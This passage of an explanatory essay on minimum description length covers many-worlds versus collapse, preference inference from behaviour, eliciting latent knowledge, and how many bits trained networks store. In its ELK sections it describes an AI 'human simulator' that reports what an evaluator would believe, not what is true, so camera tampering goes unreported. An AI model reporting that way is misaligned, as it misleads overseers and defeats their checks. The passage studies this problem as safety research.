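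Kirchner tried the score on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using 50,000 openings of children's stories. The candidate concepts came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many features, with only a few active at a time. These features scored better than features from a standard statistical method, which scored better than random ones. On random passages from the web, however, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of storing each word separately. Kirchner thinks this may be because the observations were word positions, and that phrases or clauses might work better. If so, the concepts we find depend on how we divide the data, and the theorem applies only to people who have already agreed on a division. Similarly, Demski notes in *Condensation and relevance* that both theories assume agents already agree on a few variables, such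 as the readings of scientific instruments.

Kirchner did not test whether two models with good scores learn the same concepts. One could test this by training two sparse autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points and checking whether their main features match in content and scope.

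## Can length choose between theories that predict the same data?

Two theories can disagree about the world and still give the data the same probability. MDL compares totals, so the difference between theories A and B is

[L(A) − L(B)] + [L(D|A) − L(D|B)].

If A and B assign the same probability to the data, the second bracket is zero and only the lengths of the theories remain. The odds between them stay at their starting value, however much data of this kind arrives.

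The green and grue theories of emeralds make different predictions after time t, so later data can distinguish them. Other theories make the same predictions forever, or differ only where nobody can check. If they are two wordings of one theory, the difference in length reflects only the wording. If they disagree, we can choose between them only by length, and changing the description language can change the lengths by hundreds of bits or more. Three well-known arguments, about quantum mechanics, human preferences and the knowledge of AI systems, depend on comparisons like this.

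### Many worlds or collapse

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. The spin of an atom can be in a combination of "up" and "down", but a detector always shows one or the other. In collapse theories, measuring the atom makes the wavefunction jump to one of the two outcomes. In the many-worlds theory, it never jumps. The equation applies to the detector and the person reading it as well, so the wavefunction splits into a branch where the person sees "up" and a branch where the person sees "down". Both theories use the Born rule, which says that the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its part of the wavefunction, and they predict the same results for ordinary experiments. (Some collapse theories also change the equation, so experiments could in principle distinguish them from many-worlds.)

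In *Decoherence is Simple*, an essay for physicists on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the common objection that many-worlds violates Occam's razor because it has so many worlds. He argues that the razor counts the lines of code in a theory, not the objects the code generates. Each detail a theory has to specify lowers its probability. A story with ten yes-or-no details, for example, shares its probability with 1,023 other equally detailed stories. Many-worlds doesn't specify its worlds one by one, because the equation generates them all.

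Yudkowsky imagines a spaceship that travels so far away in our expanding universe that no signal from it can ever reach us again. "The ship still exists" and "the ship vanished at the horizon" predict the same observations. The second theory has fewer objects but needs an extra law to make things vanish. By the same reasoning, a collapse theory needs an extra law that makes all but one of the branches vanish, so it should be longer than many-worlds.

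This is a good answer to the objection about the number of worlds. But it doesn't show that many-worlds is shorter overall, because a program that only simulates the wavefunction doesn't predict what any particular observer will see. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 atoms, each with a 0.9 probability of "up", and records 900 ups. In many-worlds, the final wavefunction has a branch for each of the 2^1000 possible records. To print the actual record, the program has to find the records in the wavefunction and select one. The selection takes 1,000 bits if all branches count equally and 469 bits if the program weights them by the Born rule, as with the biased coin. A collapse theory also needs 469 bits, to specify how each jump turned out. The data terms therefore cancel only if the many-worlds program includes the Born rule.

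Yudkowsky's version of Occam's razor supports this criticism. He says that a theory's complexity includes anything it has to mention explicitly, such as particular billiard balls that had to be in a particular state for a prediction to succeed. The observer's branch seems to add complexity in the same way. He also asks why measurements with two outcomes don't all look like 50/50 chances, but leaves the question open in this essay. Physicists and philosophers have tried to derive the Born rule from the rest of the theory, but no derivation is generally accepted.

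Finding the observer is not a problem only for many-worlds. A program that simulates a classical universe also needs some code to find the laboratory's notebook. So we can compare complete programs that include this code:

- The collapse program runs the equation until a measurement occurs, picks an outcome by the Born rule and deletes the other branches.
- The many-worlds program runs the equation, finds the observer's records, picks a branch by the Born rule and ignores the others.

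The many-worlds program doesn't need the instruction to delete branches or a definition of "measurement", but it does need a definition of "record", which may be just as long. Which program is shorter also depends on the programming language. Languages for quantum computers have a built-in instruction for measurement, so the collapse program would probably be shorter in one of those. No one has written either program for realistic physics. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Occam's Razor*, says that citing Solomonoff induction as a formal version of the razor is quite different from understanding how people use the razor in practice.

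### What does a person want?

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what they do. This is hard because people make mistakes. If a woman on a diet buys a cake, she may want the cake more than she wants to lose weight, or she may be acting against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether a preference for simple explanations could settle such questions.

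Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a *policy* π, which gives the person's action in every possible situation. The policy has two hidden parts. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and a *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and weaknesses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help.

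Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. The table lists four compatible planner-reward pairs for the woman on a diet. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair says about her |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Losing weight | She buys the cake against her own wishes |
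| Indifferent: produces π for every reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

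The pairs all reproduce her behaviour perfectly, so only their lengths can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are all close to the minimum length. Suppose the shortest compatible pair has n bits. A small routine can apply its planner to its reward to get π, then build the indifferent planner from π and add a reward of zero. If the routine is 200 bits long, the indifferent pair needs at most n + 200 bits. Similar routines build the other two degenerate pairs. The lengths of these routines depend on the language, but the routines use simple steps such as applying a function or looping over actions to find the largest value, and Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express them briefly.

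They also show that every pair has an opposite of about the same length. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) is compatible too. Under this pair, the woman wants to gain weight and her planner is weak-willed in reverse. A short routine converts either pair into the other by negating both parts, so their lengths differ by at most the length of that routine. An assistant that relied on length could therefore pursue the opposite of what she wants.

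The proofs don't establish whether the reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, because a reasonable pair has to state exactly how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, seeing irrelevant digits from their social security numbers changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so choosing a particular pair adds information that isn't in the policy. This argument is plausible but not conclusive. If something like the reasonable pair produces the behaviour, the shortest program for the policy might compute that pair along the way. The reasonable pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones, but it would only tie with them and with the opposite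 pair.

Several repairs keep the idea of simplicity but measure it differently:

- *Counting running time* seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to work out π again for every action it considers. But the indifferent planner runs about as fast as π itself. If planners can read the code of the reward function, a greedy planner can also recognise that the code contains π and run it once.
- *Limiting the planner or the reward separately* doesn't help, because a reward of zero is as simple as possible, and so is the greedy planner.
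- *Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex* rules out the pairs in the table. But one could still use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, dividing the complexity in any proportion.

Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge that a contrived language, like that of U_bad, could give the reasonable pair a one-bit name.

Armstrong and Mindermann instead recommend adding *normative assumptions*, which are claims about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. One common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out the anti-greedy planner, but it is too strong, because many human errors are systematic. A weaker version starts from noisy rationality and lets the planner adapt to the behaviour. People often agree about what others want and when others are being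 irrational, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind.

We could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing so confidently that he may have an even stronger one. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his behaviour that she will probably lose. The two rewards are opposites but lead to the same action. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. A brain has no such labels, so someone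 has to work out what its internal states mean.

### Two reporters with the same answers

A similar problem arises when we ask what an AI system knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

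People can supply training answers only for scenes they fully understand. At least two reporters would fit those answers perfectly:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes only the plan and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The reporters disagree when tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, and nobody can supply reliable answers for those scenes. So L(D|M) is the same for both reporters on the available data and cancels when they are compared, although the reporters are far from equivalent. If the people who label the training scenes make predictable mistakes, L(D|M) is shorter for the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

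We might hope that the direct translator is shorter than the human simulator, so that a penalty on complexity would select the right reporter. The simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world and a method of reasoning with it, while the translator only needs a mapping from human concepts to the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor records what is at each position in space, a simple loop can find the diamond.

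But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. If the predictor models the world as molecules, atoms or fields, a definition of "diamond" in those terms may become longer and longer. If the human simulator takes 10 million bits, a complexity penalty selects the translator when the translator takes 1 million bits and the simulator when the translator takes 20 million. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on the translator's length. Asking about only one topic shortens the translator, but a large enough predictor can still make it longer than the simulator. The penalty is therefore most likely to fail when we would most need a translator, for an AI that represents the world very differently from us.

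### Proposed repairs

Christiano and colleagues go through several other penalties and look for a case in which each would fail:

- *Computing time.* The simulator has to reason through the human model for each question, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work. But if the reasoning needed for the training questions is easy, the simulator's cost stays fixed while the translator's grows with the predictor. A training set with hard enough questions might restore the translator's advantage, so Christiano and colleagues see more hope here than with the complexity penalty.
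- *Use of late results.* The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, so one could penalise reporters that depend on late results. But suppose a thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond and only later decides whether to steal it. What a person will believe is then settled before the truth is.
- *Working with too many predictors.* The translator depends on the details of one predictor, while the simulator works with any predictor that outputs the same kind of video. But a simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. This check is cheap if the predictor has a short description, such as a few physical laws applied to a huge number of atoms.
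- *Inconsistent answers across scenes.* A simulator might report tampering in one scene but not in another that is almost identical. But a more elaborate simulator could choose its answers to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. A prize meant that a proposal had survived the counterexamples already listed. The organisers also give new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

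In one group of proposals, another model compresses the predictor's state before the reporter receives it, keeping enough to answer a set of questions but removing details that would reveal what a person would see. But one very efficient compressor uses the human simulator. It calculates how probable each set of answers would seem to a person and gives the more probable ones shorter codes. This discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people, so it compresses better than a method that preserves what the translator needs, but it also copies the simulator's errors. The Alignment Research Center doesn't know whether such a compressor could run in a reasonable time, and expects a practical one to mix translation with simulation.

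Another proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the predictor's state changes only slightly. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and inserting "not" into one would reverse its meaning while barely changing the state. Information distance fails for the same reason.

### Theory and experiments since 2025

Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized and proved part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer honest if it gives the most probable value under the AI's own model of the world. An evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that is optimal under the training objective is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that does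 not favor one equally capable AI over another may still produce an evaluation simulator.

A complexity penalty is not indifferent in this sense, so the second theorem doesn't rule it out. But the penalty works only if it favours the honest AI, and the theorems don't establish when it does. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables to describe the world, which leaves out the mismatch between their variables that makes the direct translator long.

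*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. In use, the model would answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Because no such evaluator is available in training, "report the truth" and "report what the best available evaluator would believe" could both fit the training data, so something other than the data has to favour the first.

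Other researchers look for the truth inside the network by training a probe, a small model that reads a property such as "this statement is true" from the network's internal activations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that such probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision. Without supervision, a method has to rely on what stands out in the network. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test with an invented person who prefers poems that mention the sun. The model was given no hint of this preference, and the paper's method, which searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model, did no better than chance.

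Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something stands out more than truth. Each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem, using either no labels or labels from much easier questions, such as which of two numbers is larger. Adding a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

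Canavan and colleagues also used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, all but one of the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exception combined many probes. Choosing the feature that stands out most in a network is different from choosing the one with the shortest description, but both can lead to a similar mistake, because the rule that is easiest to find need not be the one we asked for. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct answers to compare with.

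*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for simply asking a model how probable it thinks something is. The researchers inferred a model's belief about each case from many of its responses, then used that belief to predict its other responses. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inference, while for weak models it was a much poorer summary. So capable models seem to state probabilities that agree with the rest of their behaviour. But a model that consistently simulated a human evaluator could also pass this test, because the test only compares the model's answers with each other.

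## How many bits does a trained network contain?

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so the simplest measure of its content is the size of the file that holds them. A small classifier for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, a hidden layer of 512 units and 10 outputs has 407,050 parameters, which take about 13 million bits at 32 bits each. If it learned from 60,000 labelled pictures, listing the labels takes only about 199,000 bits, so information about the labels can make up at most a small part of the file.

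### Equivalent weight settings

Many weight settings compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. The 512 units can be arranged in 512! orders, and log₂ 512! is about 3,875, so about 3,875 of the file's bits record an ordering that has no effect on the output.

Many networks use units that pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function. If each unit can have 16 different scales, the choice of scale uses another 4 bits per unit, or 2,048 bits for the layer, without affecting the function.

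In the *bits-back argument*, Alice uses these free choices to send Bob a second message. With two hidden units, they might agree that putting the unit with the larger first weight on top means 1 and the other order means 0. With 512 units, the order can carry 3,875 bits. Bob receives those bits along with the network, so we can subtract them from the network's description length.

But 3,875 bits is only 0.03% of the file, and unnecessary precision wastes far more. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere from 0 to 16, and the network works equally well with any value between 5 and 6. Alice sends the weight as 32 binary digits. The first four identify the interval from 5 to 6, and the other 28 can carry the second message. The weight uses a net 4 bits, however many digits she sends.

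Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied this idea to neural networks in 1993. In the *variational code*, training produces a probability distribution β over weight settings instead of a single setting. Alice and Bob also agree in advance on another distribution, the prior α. Alice uses the second message as her source of randomness to pick weights from β, and sends them in the code that α defines. Bob decodes the labels with these weights, repeats Alice's training to find β, and recovers the second message. The net length is

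KL(β‖α) + E[−log₂ P(labels | weights)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and E is the average over β. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses the first term as the description length of the weights. For the single weight above, it is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The result depends on α, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls the choice of prior "seemingly arbitrary".

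### Codes for image classifiers

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several codes on two standard image collections. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The table shows how many bits, in thousands, each code needs to send all the labels to someone who already has the pictures.

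| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 166 |
| Network at 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Network after specialised file compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The paper also gives 24.1 for the variational code on MNIST. Sending the network as a file takes more bits than the plain list, even counting only the weights. With the prequential code, the best MNIST network needs 0.07 bits per label. The regret, which estimates the network's share of the total, is therefore at most 4,100 bits.

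Blier and Ollivier had trained the variational networks to minimise this kind of code length, so they didn't expect the prequential code to do so much better. They suggest that the optimisation may have fallen short, or that their choice of β, which gave each weight its own independent bell curve, was too simple. Such a distribution covers only one of the equivalent orders of the units, so Alice can't use the choice of order to send other information, and the code length includes all the bits that specify the order.

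A different weakness of the prequential code is that it recovers slowly from bad early predictions. After 1,000 pictures, one large network on CIFAR10 was already encoding new labels in fewer bits than the plain list, but its running total stayed above the list's until 5,000. The code also does not count what Alice and Bob share from the start, including the architecture and the training method. When Blier and Ollivier improved the training method for the same type of network, the code became shorter. So 4,100 bits is an upper limit on what this learner had to get from the labels, given what its designers had already built in.

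### The learning coefficient

Learning the coin's one parameter took about ½ log₂ n bits, because n observations typically determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n. An older estimate of L(M) extends this to (k/2) log₂ n bits for k parameters. For the digit classifier, this gives about 3.2 million bits, still 16 times the length of the list of labels.

The estimate assumes that different parameter settings always give different predictions, which isn't true of neural networks. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* drops this assumption and replaces k/2 with a number λ, the *learning coefficient*. The set of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum has a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks, so singling out this region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. With n data items, a tolerance of about 1/n is precise enough, which gives about λ log₂ n bits.

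The table shows three possible loss functions for a model with two weights, a and b. The last two do not depend on b.

| Loss above the minimum | Settings within ε | λ | λ log₂ n for a million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | disc of radius √ε | 1 | 20 bits |
| a² | strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 | 10 bits |
| a⁴ | strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 5 bits |

The first model has λ = k/2, as in the older estimate. A smaller λ means a more degenerate solution, whose weights can vary more without affecting the loss.

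Reordering the 512 units multiplies the volume by up to 512!, which saves up to 3,875 bits at any sample size but leaves λ unchanged. Each unit's scale lowers λ by 1/2, because the loss stays constant as the scale varies. With a million data items, the 512 scales together save about 5,100 bits, and the saving grows with more data.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove that a two-part code can achieve the excess length λ log n, up to smaller terms. They assume that the data items are independent and that some weight setting matches the true source exactly. Their code gives shorter codewords to functions that take up more of the weight space. The architecture therefore serves as the reference machine, and the same function can have different lengths in two architectures.

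Researchers have to estimate λ for a large network. They repeatedly change the weights at random near their trained values, with a bias towards low loss, and measure how far the loss rises on average. To test whether these estimates reflect compressibility, Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took copies saved at different stages of training and rounded each copy's weights to fewer and fewer evenly spaced values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Copies with a larger estimated λ needed more values. Over selected stretches of training, the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

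This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests. The fits exclude the copies outside those stretches. Both quantities also tend to rise during training, and a plot of compressibility against training steps looks much the same as the plot against λ.

Other compression methods gave less regular results:

- Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly worked as expected, but for the largest model the curve flattened late in training.
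- Adding random noise to the weights gave the expected pattern when the noise was proportional to each weight, and a more complicated one when it was the same size for all weights.
- Removing attention heads, which are components that combine information from different positions in a text, gave curves too jagged to compare with λ.

Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates depend on the settings of the random walk and may be systematically wrong. The estimates may still be useful for ranking copies of a model, but multiplying an estimate by log₂ n doesn't give a reliable number of bits.

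### Bits per parameter

Another approach is to train a network on data of known size and measure how much it can store. Blier and Ollivier point out that random labels are almost certainly incompressible, by the same counting argument as for coin tosses. But ordinary training can make a network reproduce them perfectly. The weights must then contain the bits saved on the labels, because otherwise the network and any remaining errors would together describe the labels in fewer bits than the labels themselves take up.

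Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random, which makes 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. No rule connects one person's facts with another's, so a model can only memorise them. They count only the bits in the names and facts, so learning how a biography is usually worded doesn't add to a model's total. They also need the facts to be random because an architecture could have any fixed set of biographies built in, as U_bad does with its string.

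Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and none stored more than 2.3. A million biographies, including the names, contain about 55 million bits, so about 30 million parameters are enough to store them. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

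Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on larger and larger collections of random strings. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits. They added up the bits that each model saved in encoding the strings, compared with random guessing. The total rose with the size of the collection and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, the information in about 36,000 of the strings. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

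Real text also contains patterns that a model can learn without memorising any particular passage. To separate this learning from memorisation, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model trained on much more text. If a passage takes 200 bits under the reference model and 150 under the model they are testing, they count the 50-bit difference as memorised. If the tested model needs 210 bits, they count nothing. A passage that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰ doesn't count as memorised if the reference model can compute the number too. But the result depends on the reference model, because a better one needs fewer bits for the same passage, so less counts as memorised.

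The number of bits per parameter also depends on the task and the training. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted Morris and colleagues' method to small networks with random labels and found only 0.785. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. All these results are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, since longer or better training might store more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless builds on the range from 2 to 4 to estimate the size of commercial models from the facts they can reproduce.

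On web text, Morris and colleagues found that models began to generalise only once the data exceeded their capacity. They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples. But this can't be the only reason models generalise. Song and Ye trained networks on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible questions. Some of their smaller networks had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers, but learned to answer the other half as quickly as the training half. Larger networks memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as *grokking*. Song and Ye think the outcome depends largely on whether memorising or generalising is faster, and larger networks memorise faster.

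### What a short code guarantees

A short code can guarantee good predictions on new data if people fix the code in advance. A rule that is wrong in a share e of all cases has a probability of only (1 − e)^m of getting m random training examples right. There are few short rules, so it is unlikely that any bad one among them gets that lucky. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of L bits that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

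(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 1.4%. For the digit classifier's file of 13 million bits, it gives far more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. The network may still predict well, because the same function could have a much shorter code.

Yang and colleagues wanted to use the prequential regret as L. The prequential code never describes the weights, so they first had to relate the regret to the weights. They prove that the average regret is at least the average length of the trained weights in a code that gives short codewords to weights the training procedure often produces from the same inputs. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels well, but not to memorise them so thoroughly that one could read them off the weights. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network.

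They then derive a limit on test errors, but it is too loose to rule anything out. Their code also has to specify which items were in the training set. Ten items can be divided into five training items and five test items in 252 ways. Suppose a network gets all five training items right and all five test items wrong. A random division would put all five right answers in the training set with probability 1/252. The limit excludes only outcomes less probable than δ/2 times 1/252, and a larger regret lowers this threshold further. It therefore allows the network to fail on every test item, as it does for data sets of any size.

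The experimental results are more convincing. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR10 with different settings. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, compared with only 0.08 for an estimate of the information that the weights hold about the training data. In a smaller test with 100 classes of images, three networks that had barely learned their training data had negative regret, which can't be a description length.

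Even a valid guarantee covers only new data from the same source, so it does not rule out shortcuts like the copying rule for nested arithmetic problems.

### Equal totals, different knowledge

Song and Ye's experiments with the prime 113 use 6,328 training questions, whose answers take about 43,000 bits to list. A network that has memorised the answers predicts them perfectly, and so does one that has learned to divide, so both save the full 43,000 bits. The two networks give different answers only to questions outside the training set.

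Two networks can store the same facts but differ in what they can do with them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models on many differently worded biographies of each person and others on a single biography per person, repeated 1,000 times. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. But in earlier work by the same researchers, models trained on only one wording could recite a biography but almost always failed to answer questions about it, such as when the person was born.

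Two models can also store the same number of bits but different facts. If Allen-Zhu and Li drew a new birth date, employer and university for every person and trained a second model on the results, each person would still account for 47.6 bits, but the stored facts could differ for almost everyone.

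## Is a decoded world-model in the network or in the decoder?

To find out which facts or world-model a network has stored, researchers have to decode its internal states. They use an *interpretation map*, a rule that assigns these states to the states of a proposed world-model, and check whether the two match. But the match may come from the map rather than the network, because with a flexible enough map, researchers can find almost any world-model in almost any network, or even in a rock.

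### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates the argument with a rock, an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing the rock, so its exact physical state never repeats, and each minute has its own set of states, s₁ to s₇. If A stands for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton should. The same method works for any other automaton.

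Chalmers objects that the map covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from A to B however it got into A, and it would also need the right transitions for states that never came up. But he shows that a system can easily meet this requirement if the automaton takes no input. The system needs only a clock, which reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial position gives the map a new series of physical states to use.

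If the automaton takes inputs, the system also needs a memory that records them. Suppose a device that outputs 0 whatever it receives is given a dial and an input memory. By the same definition, it implements an automaton that tests each number for primality and then outputs 0 whatever the result. The device does none of this testing; the map computes from the recorded inputs which state the tester would be in.

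Chalmers avoids this result by describing an automaton's state as a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect each other as the components do. Few systems meet these conditions for a complex automaton. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open system implements, over a finite time, the sequence of states from one particular run of an automaton.

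Another reply is that the map supplies the whole computation. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that by Putnam's logic, a list of whole numbers implements any Turing machine, because we can match step N of the machine with the number N. This mapping only lists the steps of the computation.

### The map's share of the bits

Counting bits makes the last reply more precise. Suppose an automaton with 8 states runs for 1,000 steps. A map that lists the automaton's state at each step takes 3,000 bits. If the automaton follows a simple rule, the map can be much shorter, because it can contain the rule and apply it once for each step that has passed. So a short map doesn't prove that the rock is computing anything. The rock doesn't make the description any shorter, since anyone with a clock could apply the same rule. By contrast, reading a sum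 off a calculator takes only a list of what the ten digits look like, and no rule for adding.

This suggests measuring an interpretation by three lengths and a baseline. Let W be the proposed world-model, φ the interpretation map and D whatever the interpretation has to account for. D might be the positions in a series of board games, or a network's outputs after researchers have altered its internal states. The total is

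L(φ) + L(W) + L(D|φ, W),

where the last term is the number of bits needed to correct the mistakes that φ and W make about D. The baseline is the total for a decoder that doesn't have the trained network's internal states. It might get the network's input instead, or the internal states of an untrained network. If the trained network doesn't lower the total, the decoder could have produced the match without it.

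In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use a similar sum for explanations of networks in general, adding the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to make it match the network's behaviour. Because researchers can inspect a network exactly, without noise, they look for the simplest explanation whose errors stay below a chosen limit, rather than trading the two terms off against each other. They apply this limit to every component that the explanation covers, to rule out correct but trivial explanations such as calling each component "a mathematical function". They acknowledge that the length of an explanation depends on the goals and abilities of the person who receives it.

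The baseline is hard to beat when the world-model has short rules. In the board game Othello, for example, the moves so far determine the position. A map could recover the moves from a network's internal states and then apply the rules. This would give the right position for any network that keeps track of the moves, whether or not it represents a board. Applying the rules adds little length, because the rules of Othello are short and the total already includes them in L(W).

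### Control tasks and MDL probes

Researchers who study language models met this problem with probes, interpretation maps for a single property. A probe might read a word's part of speech from a network's internal state, and until about 2019 researchers usually took high accuracy as evidence that the network represents the property. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* to find out how much of the accuracy comes from the probe. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. The network can't have learned these tags from ordinary text, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang recommended choosing probes that do much better on the real task than on the control task.

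In 2020 Tiago Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic difficulty. A network computes its internal state h(X) from its input X, so for any property Y,

I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The internal state can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself does. If no two sentences lead to the same internal state, it contains exactly as much, even in an untrained network. So it isn't very informative to learn that the information is present, and what training can improve is how easily a probe can extract it.

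*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, measures this ease in bits. Alice sends Bob a tag for every word in a text using a prequential code, with a probe as the learner and the network's internal states as the shared inputs. The first block is 0.1% of the tags, and each further block roughly doubles the number sent so far. For n words and K possible tags, with blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the total is

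L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(tags tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | internal states),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ tags. A rule that takes many examples to learn makes the early blocks expensive.

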